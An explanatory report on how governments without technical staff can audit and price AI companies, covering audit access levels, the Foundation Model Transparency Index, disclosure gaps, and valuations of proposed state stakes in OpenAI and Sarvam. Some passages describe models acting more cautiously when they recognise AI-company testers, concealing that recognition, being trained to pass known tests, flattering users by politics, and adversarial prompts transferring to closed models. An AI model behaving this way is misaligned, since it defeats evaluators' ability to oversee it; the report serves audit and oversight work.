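# How governments without technical staff can price and audit a private AI company's systems

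## What a government needs to know about an AI company, and why it is hard to find out

Government agencies buy AI companies' services, treasuries may be offered shares in the companies, and regulators may have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. In each case, officials rely largely on what the company has said about itself. Many have no colleague who can check those statements by reading a training log or designing a test.

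The best documented examples are American, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal agencies for Congress and publishes its findings. Some of the officials interviewed for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had difficulty reaching data scientists who could evaluate contractors' proposals, and officials also found AI costs hard to understand. Agencies were still buying AI, and federal use of it reportedly more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to GAO. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports.

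The Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, lost AI specialists and procurement staff at about the same time. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* (2026) reports that the agency's list of AI uses grew from 10 in 2022 to 129, and that roughly 80% of the uses on the list in June 2025 involved contracting. It also reports that the procurement office lost more than 40% of its staff between May and June 2025, and that one research division lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. These bodies all have some technical staff, the Pentagon most of all, but too few of them are free to examine a particular contract or model.

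### Price, claim and risk

To price a service, an official needs to know what other customers pay for the same service or what it costs the company to provide it. To price shares, the official also needs to know the company's revenue and debts, and the rights the shares carry.

Checking a claim is a narrower job that requires a statement precise enough to be true or false and access to the evidence that would settle it. If a company states how much computing it used to train a model, its records can show whether the figure is right, provided they have not been falsified.

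Judging a risk is the most open-ended of the three tasks. The official has to estimate what a system could do if it were misused or malfunctioned, estimate how well the safeguards hold, and decide how much harm the public should tolerate. An engineer can't make that last decision for the government. Succeeding at one task also doesn't settle the others, since a company's claims may all be true even though its product is dangerous, and a safe product can still be not worth its price.

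### Why the company knows more

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows much more than the other about what they are trading or judging. It does damage even if nobody lies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect on frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the best current performance. Careful developers pay for safety work, but less careful ones can make similar claims while spending less, and a customer who cannot tell them apart has no reason to pay the careful developer more.

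Whenever governments buy or regulate something complicated, they know somewhat less about it than the company that makes it. A city knows less about steel than the contractor who builds its bridge, but the bridge stays where it is, and the city can have it inspected by an engineer who has never worked for that contractor. As Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, drug manufacturers conduct clinical trials under a framework that the Food and Drug Administration established, and the molecule sold in pharmacies is the one that went through the trial. The government does some car testing itself. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts AI with the work of the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars carrying dummies into walls and publishes the data.

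Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. This can happen even if the model itself does not change. A company can change what the system does by relaxing a filter, connecting the model to a new tool, or altering the standing instructions that accompany every user's request. Developers also keep many versions at once, including internal research models and variants for particular customers, so a government may receive a correct report on one version and use another.

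Testing AI models is difficult even for specialists. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific settings of the test. One reason is that a model's behaviour can depend on who appears to be using it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the identity they presented. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, so the finding does not make testing worthless. However, older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer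 ones no longer do, so testers are now less likely to notice the problem.

Hatheway holds that most researchers able to evaluate frontier AI systems work for the laboratories that build them, and puts the share of new AI PhDs who go directly into the private sector at nearly 70%. That figure includes all private employers, so it is only indirect evidence that the laboratories employ most of the qualified evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment by lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi and eleven others, also observes that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise. According to its contributor notes, one author has since moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI, though another author went to a California state agency.

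Hiring one clever person is not enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because it cannot audit the work of a role it lacks. A government that has filled three out of ten posts is far from meeting that demanding standard.

### Audit, evaluation and verification

People use the words for checking AI loosely. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes "evaluators" as people who "audit" systems. Brundage and colleagues distinguish the terms. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true. Evaluation is any measurement of what an AI system does or how its developer works. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, systems and claims, and states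 a conclusion.

Suppose a company says that its model refuses requests for help with building weapons. A tester can check this by sending the model such requests and seeing whether it refuses. The result is a yes or no, perhaps with a refusal rate.

An evaluation can begin without any claim from the company. The tester might measure how often the refusals fail when a user rephrases the request or spreads it over several innocent-looking conversations, and how useful the model's help would be if they failed. A model that never refused but knew nothing about weapons would fail the verification, but a tester evaluating it might judge it fairly harmless.

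An audit of the same company covers both and also examines the organisation. The auditor checks whether the tested model is the one the public uses, and whether customers or employees have a version without the refusals. The auditor also reads the company's own test results and finds out who had the authority to stop the release. The verification can succeed and the audit still end badly, for example because thieves could copy the model from a poorly guarded server and remove the refusals.

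Verification can also be only as informative as the claim being verified. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that says only that it thought about safety before deploying a system. An official could confirm this and learn nothing useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements.

None of this produces a price. To value shares, a government needs an audit of the accounts, which is an older and more settled practice, and a judgement about the company's future, which auditors don't provide.

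### What the auditor may look at

How much these checks can establish depends on the auditor's access to the model, which the field describes in terms borrowed from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the computations inside it. Grey-box access is anything in between. It may include the model's intermediate written reasoning or its logits, the raw scores it computes for each possible next piece of text before turning them into probabilities.

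In the weapons example, a black-box tester learns only that the model refused. A grey-box tester may also see from the scores that it came close to answering. A white-box tester can retrain a copy to remove the refusals and see what the model would answer without them.

Researchers disagree less about the value of black-box access than the titles of their papers suggest. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents it as the minimum for an informative audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system and carries less risk for the company than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that a rigorous audit needs more. Both can be right, because the minimum for an informative audit may not be enough for a rigorous one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is less convincing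 when it claims that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That is true only if the tester reaches the same configuration as the public does, and Transluce's experiment gives a reason for doubt even then.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. Giving them files alone would not be enough. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people who can explain them.

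### The four AI Assurance Levels

An official who cannot judge the work behind an audit report needs some other way to know how far to rely on it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. A level indicates how much confidence the audit can give, not how well the company performed, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

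| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance (weeks to a few months) | Several versions of one system through a black-box interface, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | Tests of this system, in the time available, turned up no glaring problem |
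| AAL-2, moderate assurance (months at least) | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high assurance (several years) | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeds an agreed size |
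| AAL-4, very high assurance (continuous) | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records, the chips themselves and the buildings, at short notice | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw and nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions even if it has tried to evade them |

In the weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor designs requests, sends them with the filters on and off, and reports on the refusals. The auditor still doesn't know whether a more skilful attacker would get through, and will learn of any unfiltered version kept for another customer only if the company mentions it.

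At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own refusal tests and interviews the people who approved the release. A statistical signature of the model's behaviour helps confirm that the audited model is the one in public use. These checks should reveal negligence or a habit of reporting only favourable results, but a company determined to hide its unfiltered model could probably still do so.

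AAL-3 would make a secret model much harder to hide, because the auditor would follow training and releases as they happened, and the model would leave some computing use unaccounted for. Auditors at this level could no longer be paid by the company they examine. At AAL-4, auditors would not rely on the company's records either. The chips would produce signed evidence of their own identity and settings, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and separate teams would check the same facts independently. Brundage and colleagues based this level partly on arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

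For a government, the important boundary lies between AAL-2 and AAL-3. An audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 can catch errors but is unlikely to catch fraud, so an official who relies on one is still assuming that the company is honest. The paper, which appeared in January 2026, rated AAL-3 as very difficult at the least and AAL-4 as infeasible. It suggested that they might become possible in early and late 2027 respectively if heavy investment began soon. AAL-1 audits already existed in a few early cases, and AAL-2 was expected to become practicable by the middle of 2026. The paper recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced companies and AAL-1 as the floor for the rest. Its cost estimates, which are very uncertain by its own account, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

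The scale is imprecise in places. Its description of AAL-1 specifies black-box access but adds written reasoning and logits, which the same paper's glossary counts as grey-box. The scale is also a proposal from interested parties. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* (2026), and several co-authors work for organisations that already assess models. No authority backs the levels, and in September 2026 Krywko still found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The levels are still useful because of the column on trust, which lets an official with no technical training ask an auditor what the conclusion takes for granted and understand the answer.

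### Ways to proceed without staff

A state without its own experts has five main ways to price or audit a company's AI systems. First, it can rely on audits that the company buys, which is the usual arrangement today. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan objects that these evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested some models before release, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it describes safety claims as resting entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. Second, the state can borrow outside experts for a single inquiry. Third, it can build a public testing body, if it is willing to keep funding it. The American centre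 receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to AP. Fourth, the state can compel companies by law to disclose information and hire experts to read it. Fifth, it can measure the physical traces of AI development, such as the number of chips a company runs and the power they draw.

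## What AI companies decline to disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Whichever of these routes a government takes, it can start with what the company has already published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the main AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. (A foundation model is a large model on which people build many other products.) Researchers from Stanford University, the MIT Media Lab and Princeton University created the index, according to the project's results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The paper that introduced the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), lists encouraging developers to share more among its aims.

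### How companies earn points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's third edition, which appeared in December 2025 and has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing and labour; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks; and 36 concern what happens after release. One indicator covers the amount of computing used in the final training run, another the cost of building the model, and another the five largest government contracts for it.

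The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports and were given four weeks to do so, plus up to two more on request. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent they built on Anthropic's Claude 4. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

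Each company then saw its draft scores and had a week to send a first reply. Many went on to email and meet with the team, and on average they clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 19 indicators. The average score rose 9.7 points during this stage, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

A company's score partly reflects how much effort it put into reporting. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, mainly because they supplied facts that no outsider could have found. The gap may also exist partly because secretive companies are less willing to write reports.

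### The 2025 scores

The 13 companies scored an average of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, followed by Writer (72), AI21 Labs (66), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31), Alibaba (26) and Mistral (18). xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. One passage of the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but only the higher figures produce the published average.

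The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points. That fall exaggerates the change, because the researchers altered the test. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the new criteria, and only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same. The index also added four companies, which averaged 21.5. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and the latest index lost only five or six points on average. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

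Better evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and the size of its training data in 2024, but neither in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model at the time. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report for the index also fell from 74% to 30%.

Companies scored lowest on disclosing the properties of their training data, with 15% of the available points. They earned 25% on how much people use the models and for what, 26% on compute, and 29% on the models' impact. They earned 69% on both rules for users and release practices. A company gives up little by publishing its rules for users, and doing so can help it in court.

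### Points for false answers

Wan and colleagues don't describe any check on whether a company's answers are true, so a company that invented a training cost could earn the same point as one that reported it honestly. IBM said its model cost $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for trying out settings, the final pre-training run and later training. The AI company Writer reported $7–8 million, mostly for computing. Both may be right, but a government would need to see invoices before using such figures in a negotiation.

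Even accurate answers can mislead. Meta estimated that training its model emitted 1,999 tonnes of greenhouse gases, but in the same statement it also reported zero emissions, because it matches its electricity use with clean energy. Readers need to know the two accounting methods to understand why the figures differ.

A company can also earn a point without revealing the information. The researchers generally award the point if the company lacks the information and names the firm that holds it, or if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. This helps an official find out whom to ask, but some information may remain hidden even at a company with a high score.

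A few indicators help outsiders check a company's claims, because they require the company to publish the code and prompts behind its tests. AI21 Labs and IBM published these for tests of ability, only IBM for tests of risk, and no company for tests of safeguards. A ministry with no engineers could pay a university to rerun IBM's tests. For most other companies, it would have to devise its own tests or take the results on trust. The index is probably most useful to such a ministry as a list of questions for a tender.

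### What companies keep back

The table lists seven kinds of information that companies often withhold. The counts come from Wan and colleagues, and the entries on internal deployments and evaluators' contracts come from the December 2025 survey by Brundage and colleagues.

| Information | What companies disclose | Government decision that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Eight of 13 reveal nothing about its size or make-up and give no outside access; only IBM names its licensed sources | Whether using the model could involve an agency in copyright or privacy disputes |
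| Training compute | Only IBM and Writer give a total | Whether the model falls under a law with a compute threshold |
| Costs | Only IBM and Writer give the cost of building the model | Whether a price is fair, or so low that it will probably rise |
| Unfavourable test results | Four of 13 publish risk tests when they release a model | Whether to permit a release, or use the model in a hospital |
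| Internal deployments | Outside assessors usually cannot see systems that only staff use | Whether safety rules should apply before release |
| Security incidents | Companies earn 43% of the points for monitoring after release, which include incident reporting | Whether to entrust the company with citizens' records, or suspend a contract |
| Contracts with evaluators | The terms are confidential, and regulators rarely see them | How far to rely on an evaluator's report |

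Missing information about training data also makes test results harder to use. If a model's training data included the test questions, it may score well because it memorized the answers. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its tests, although 12 publish scores for ability. An agency that uses those scores to choose between two models may therefore pick the one that memorized more of the test, even if the other is more capable.

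Companies have less reason to publish tests of risk than tests of ability, since good ability scores attract customers, while evidence of danger may lead to lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld a negative finding. An official who reads three favourable results doesn't know how many tests the company ran.

The evaluator's contract can determine what the evaluator may test, for how long, and whether anyone may publish the result. Without seeing the contract, an official can't tell whether a report omits cyberattacks because the evaluator found nothing, didn't test for them, or wasn't allowed to write about them.

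The index scores one released flagship model per company, so it provides little information about internal deployments. Brundage and colleagues expect this gap to matter more over time because developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use or give them only to selected customers.

### Telling good reasons from bad ones

Google declined to disclose information for 30 of the 100 indicators and gave specific reasons for some of them. It argued that details about training data could help attackers poison the data by planting material that corrupts a model. It also argued that competitors could combine compute figures with other details to work out its methods. Anthropic gave the same one-sentence explanation for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive advantage.

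Some secrecy protects other people. A full description of how a model might assist a biological attack could help someone carry one out, and usage records contain customers' private conversations. Trade secrets deserve some protection too, since a company that had to give away its methods would have less reason to develop them. But other motives for secrecy serve only the company. Wan and colleagues note that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data. If a copyright claim is justified, the public gains nothing when the company hides the evidence.

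Companies seldom admit to such motives, so outsiders have to infer them, partly from whether a competitor has published the same information. IBM and Writer disclosed their compute and costs, so disclosure is possible. This is weaker evidence against Google, because IBM's model has only about 8 billion parameters and competitors have less to learn from it.

Comparing a company's disclosures from year to year is often more revealing. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but declined to name one in 2025. Unless the arrangement had changed, withholding the name seems to have protected no secret.

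An official can also ask for a less detailed answer. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason to withhold other information, but both published enough about their defences against model theft to earn the index's point for it. A company that can't reveal an exact compute figure may be able to say whether it is above a legal threshold. Anthropic has published patterns from a million customer conversations without publishing the conversations themselves.

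The most useful test is whether the company will let an independent expert read the material in confidence. A company may keep a document from the public because it could help competitors or attackers, but that is a much weaker reason to keep it from one expert bound to secrecy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted safety document from Anthropic and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. An official can ask for the same arrangement without understanding the document. A refusal doesn't prove bad faith, but the company should then have to explain what harm it expects from letting that expert read the document.

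### Freedom of information

A company that trusts a private auditor may still refuse to give papers to a government, because journalists and competitors can request them under freedom of information law. The main laws protect some of this information. In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information supplied by outsiders. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A company would be wise to get that assurance in writing before sending anything. Under a 1987 executive order, federal agencies must generally warn a company before releasing papers the company has marked confidential, so that the company can object.

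Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information received in confidence and material whose release would harm commercial interests. The European Union's regulation on access to documents also protects commercial interests. In both Britain and the EU, a strong enough public interest can override the exemption for commercial interests, and the exemptions don't prevent leaks or theft.

Officials can lower the risk by reading the most sensitive papers at the company's offices and leaving the copies there. Any notes they take away are still government records, and without the copies, officials may later be unable to show a court what they read. The company's fear is therefore a poor reason to withhold the papers entirely, though it is a fair reason to negotiate how officials see them.

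### The case for deeper access

Documents alone don't show how a model behaves, and Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that sending it questions doesn't show enough either. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box tester mostly finds the failures they thought to look for. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault.

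A tester who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a request will push the model towards a forbidden answer. The resulting text often looks like gibberish that a human tester would be unlikely to type. Researchers have built such attacks on openly available models and found that some of them also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An attacker can therefore benefit from white-box methods against a closed model even when the auditor has only black-box access.

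Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can compare the model's answers to conservative and liberal users, but may miss the questions on which those answers differ. White-box access lets the auditor examine whether the model's internal computations distinguish the two groups at all. If they do not, this kind of flattery is much less likely. Techniques for examining such computations were imperfect in 2024, and nobody had yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

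The paper adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers documents, source code, training data and the company's own test results. This may be the easiest kind of access for a government without engineers to use, because a lawyer can read the record of a decision to release a model and ask why the company went ahead after a bad test result.

Companies reply that deeper access could leak their models, and that a thief could remove the safeguards. In 2021, Google told the European Union, without offering evidence, that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues suggest keeping the model on the company's computers, where auditors could run their analyses remotely and receive only the results. Auditors who need full access could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit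 nuclear sites. Confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors would forbid them from disclosing what they remember. Casper and colleagues also point out that companies already take a comparable risk with their own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

This answers most of the objection, but the remote method was unfinished. A clever recipient may be able to reconstruct the weights from some results that look harmless, and the paper treats the design of a secure and flexible connection as an open problem. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models and would benefit from wider access.

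### Outside assessment since then

By December 2025 practice had moved only a little in this direction. Brundage and colleagues found that government institutes in Britain and the United States had received deeper access than most evaluators, and that before release developers fixed some of the problems the institutes identified. This supports the case for deeper access, but it doesn't show how many of those problems a black-box tester would have missed.

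Other evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, the inside of a model or even basic documentation. They seldom had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. Some companies wouldn't promise to keep the test questions out of future training, and training on them could make the test unreliable for the next model. Providers sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, or substituted a weaker version when their servers were busy, without telling the evaluator.

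When companies published results, they often omitted the methods and sometimes the evaluators' names. Google DeepMind typically gave no names. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture, and of no outside testing of a Chinese system before release. They estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier evaluation at specialised nonprofits and government institutes. Where they had no published source, they relied on their own experience, including their experience of the obstacles they describe.

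Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 and issued a first statement of common standards. As of September 2026, evaluators still had not agreed on what a rigorous audit involves, so an official who receives an audit report still needs to ask what the evaluator saw, how long the work took and who could have stopped the report's publication.

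## Pricing shares in an AI company: the proposed US stake in OpenAI and India's stake in Sarvam

Private AI companies rarely publish the accounts and share terms that a treasury would need to price their shares, but the press reports a valuation whenever a large company raises money. In 2026 the United States and India each considered owning part of an AI company, and in both cases the only price came from private investors.

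### The OpenAI proposal

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would hold assets tied to the growth of AI companies and pass the gains to the public. The Financial Times reported in July that Altman had offered 5% of OpenAI, and that Anthropic, Google and Meta might give up stakes of the same size. The news outlet SAN compares the plan to Alaska's fund, which pays residents a dividend from the state's oil wealth.

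The talks had not led to an announced deal by late November 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that no details were public as of July. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Trump answered "I might" when TIME asked him in the autumn about investing in the two companies. On 25 November, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* still described the OpenAI stake only as something Altman had discussed in July.

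In *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, Deutscher (2026) valued the stake at $42.6 billion, 5% of the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. By the same method, it was worth $62.5 billion in November, when OpenAI raised $11 billion at a reported $1.25 trillion valuation. Private investors and the company agreed on both valuations without the government's involvement.

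Those investors may have had reasons to pay that a government doesn't share. Amazon committed $50 billion in February, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to the business outlet Nairametrics. Amazon rents out computing and Nvidia sells chips, so they can earn back part of their investment if OpenAI spends it with them, whereas the Treasury would have only its shares.

The price also moved quickly. OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion in the autumn round, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting. Two investors quoted in CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* remembered the original target as $1.5 trillion. A 5% stake would have been worth $70 billion at the lower target and $75 billion at the higher one. These valuations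 all come from unnamed people, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

Even if OpenAI donates the shares, as reports cited in American Action Forum's *ai brought to you by the feds* say it might, the government has reason to price them, because a company can want something other than cash in return. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised the possibility that Altman was seeking the government's goodwill or its contracts. Officials who believe they are receiving $42.6 billion may concede more than they would for half that amount. Congress, which may need to approve the plan, would also want to compare it with S. 4825, a bill before the Senate that would make certain AI companies transfer 50% of their equity to a public fund.

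### How a post-money valuation is made

A post-money valuation is the latest price per share multiplied by the company's total number of shares after the new investment. Suppose a company has 90 million shares and sells 10 million new ones to investors for $100 million, or $10 each. It now has 100 million shares, so its post-money valuation is $1 billion. Subtracting the $100 million of new cash gives the pre-money valuation, $900 million.

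OpenAI's March figure has the same structure. The company raised $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, giving a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The new investors therefore bought about 14% of the company, and the valuation assumes that the other 86% was worth the same per share.

That assumption would be reasonable if all shares were alike, but investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. A common one is the right to be repaid first if someone buys the company. The investors can then either take their money back or convert their shares into ordinary ones, which entitles them to a proportional part of the sale price.

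Suppose the investors in the example have this right, and a buyer later pays $300 million for the company. The investors would claim repayment of their $100 million, because converting would give them only 10% of the sale price, or $30 million. The ordinary holders, who own 90% of the shares, would divide the remaining $200 million. Each 1% of the company would then be worth $10 million to the investors and about $2.2 million to an ordinary holder, although the valuation had put both at $10 million.

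| Sale price of the company | What 1% pays an investor with the right | What 1% pays an ordinary holder |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| $300 million | $10 million | $2.2 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |

The right matters only if the company does badly, but it raises the post-money valuation from the day the investors pay. Suppose everyone expects the company to sell for either $300 million or $1 billion, with equal chances. The investors receive $100 million in both cases, so, ignoring interest, $100 million is a sensible price for their shares. But the expected sale price of the whole company is only $650 million. Even if everyone is honest and calculates correctly, the post-money valuation of $1 billion is 54% too high.

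*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020), by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, re-estimated the value of 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. It took the rights of each class of share from the companies' legal filings and valued each class separately with a model. The reported valuations averaged 48% above the model's fair value, and for 14 companies they were more than double it. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%. By the model's estimate, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion.

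One of Gornall and Strebulaev's examples is the payments company Square, which sold shares at $15.46 each in 2014, at a valuation of $6 billion. Square guaranteed the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it went public. When it went public a year later at $9 a share, it had to give them extra shares to make up the difference. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that Square's fair value at the time of the 2014 round was about $2.2 billion.

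This study is not enough reason to cut OpenAI's valuation by a third, because its fair values depend on the model used and the companies it covered were much smaller than OpenAI. The gap also shrinks as a public listing approaches, because preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones when a company lists. But OpenAI has delayed its listing, and public reports of its offer give a percentage but don't establish which class of share the government would get. If the government got ordinary shares, $42.6 billion would be closer to an upper limit than to an estimate.

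A ministry can investigate this with a lawyer and no engineers. Many large American start-ups, including OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, where a company must file the charter that sets out its classes of shares. Anyone can order a copy. Side agreements with individual investors may stay private, so the lawyer should also ask the company to list them.

A government's percentage stake can shrink when the company issues new shares. If OpenAI raises the planned maximum of $20 billion in its autumn round, and if the $1.25 trillion valuation includes that money, the new investors will own 1.6% of the company. A government that held 5% before the round would then hold about 4.9%. A contract can protect a shareholder against this, but the government would have to ask for that protection.

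### Other ways to value the company

A treasury that doubts the investors' price can hire a valuer to produce another. Valuers mostly use three methods, and all of them need information that a private company can withhold.

Discounted cash flow starts from the cash the company will have left each year after paying its costs. The valuer divides the cash expected *t* years from now by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly return an investor would demand for the risk, and adds up the results. At a rate of 10%, $100 billion arriving in ten years is worth $38.6 billion today. At 20%, it is worth $16.2 billion. Most of the cash that investors hope for from a young AI company lies far in the future, so two honest valuers who agree on every forecast may still differ by a factor of two because they chose different rates. They also need to know what the company earns from each product, what it pays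 for computing, how much computing it has promised to buy in later years, and what it owes.

To use the comparable-companies method, the valuer finds a similar business with a known price. If that business is worth 20 times its yearly revenue, a company with revenue of $10 billion might be worth $200 billion. The valuer needs audited revenue, because start-ups often multiply their latest month's sales by twelve and announce the result as annual revenue. Profit margins also matter, because a company that spends 90 cents on computing for every dollar of sales is worth less than one that spends 30 cents.

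Anthropic, the company most comparable to OpenAI, had no settled price either. In early November, Bloomberg reported that prospective buyers were discussing a valuation of $1.2–1.3 trillion for its planned listing, while some investors gave Reuters a figure of about $1.5 trillion. Listed technology companies have firmer prices, but the Congressional Research Service notes that American share prices were historically high relative to company earnings in August 2026. If the market is overpriced, valuing an AI company by comparison with listed companies will overprice it too.

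Replacement cost is what a competitor would have to spend to build the same company again, including its chips, data and failed training runs. The company's asset lists, leases and payroll would show most of this. The researchers are harder to price, and they may be the company's most valuable asset. Harish Mehta, a founder of the Indian software industry's association, argues in Hindustan Times' *Should the government own a piece of AI companies?* that a model's value lies in the researchers who keep improving it, and that they take much of it with them when they leave. Chips have market prices, so a government that paid for a company's chips can work out what it contributed, even if it can't work out what the company is worth.

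### India's stake in Sarvam

Sarvam AI, founded in Bengaluru in 2023, builds models for Indian languages. In 2025 the government selected it for the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that gives chosen developers subsidised access to chips. The government received compulsorily convertible debentures in exchange, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission Support*, which relays a report in The Economic Times. Such debentures are loans that must eventually turn into shares. According to the report, they were expected to convert during Sarvam's $300 million funding round and give the government 1–2% of a company worth about $1.5 billion. In July 2026, Raj's *What Centre's proposed stake in Sarvam means for India's AI ambitions* still described the stake as a reported proposal.

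This arrangement suits a government with no valuers. Officials can hand over the chips without valuing a young company, then take their shares at a price set by investors who are risking their own money. The officials must still value the chips, and the class of share they get depends on the debentures' terms. If they get ordinary shares at the price of preferred ones, they overpay, like the ordinary holder in the earlier example.

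The investors' price also reflects more than a judgement of Sarvam's prospects. The Indian technology company HCLTech provided $150 million of the first $234 million and will develop models with Sarvam for its own clients, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026).

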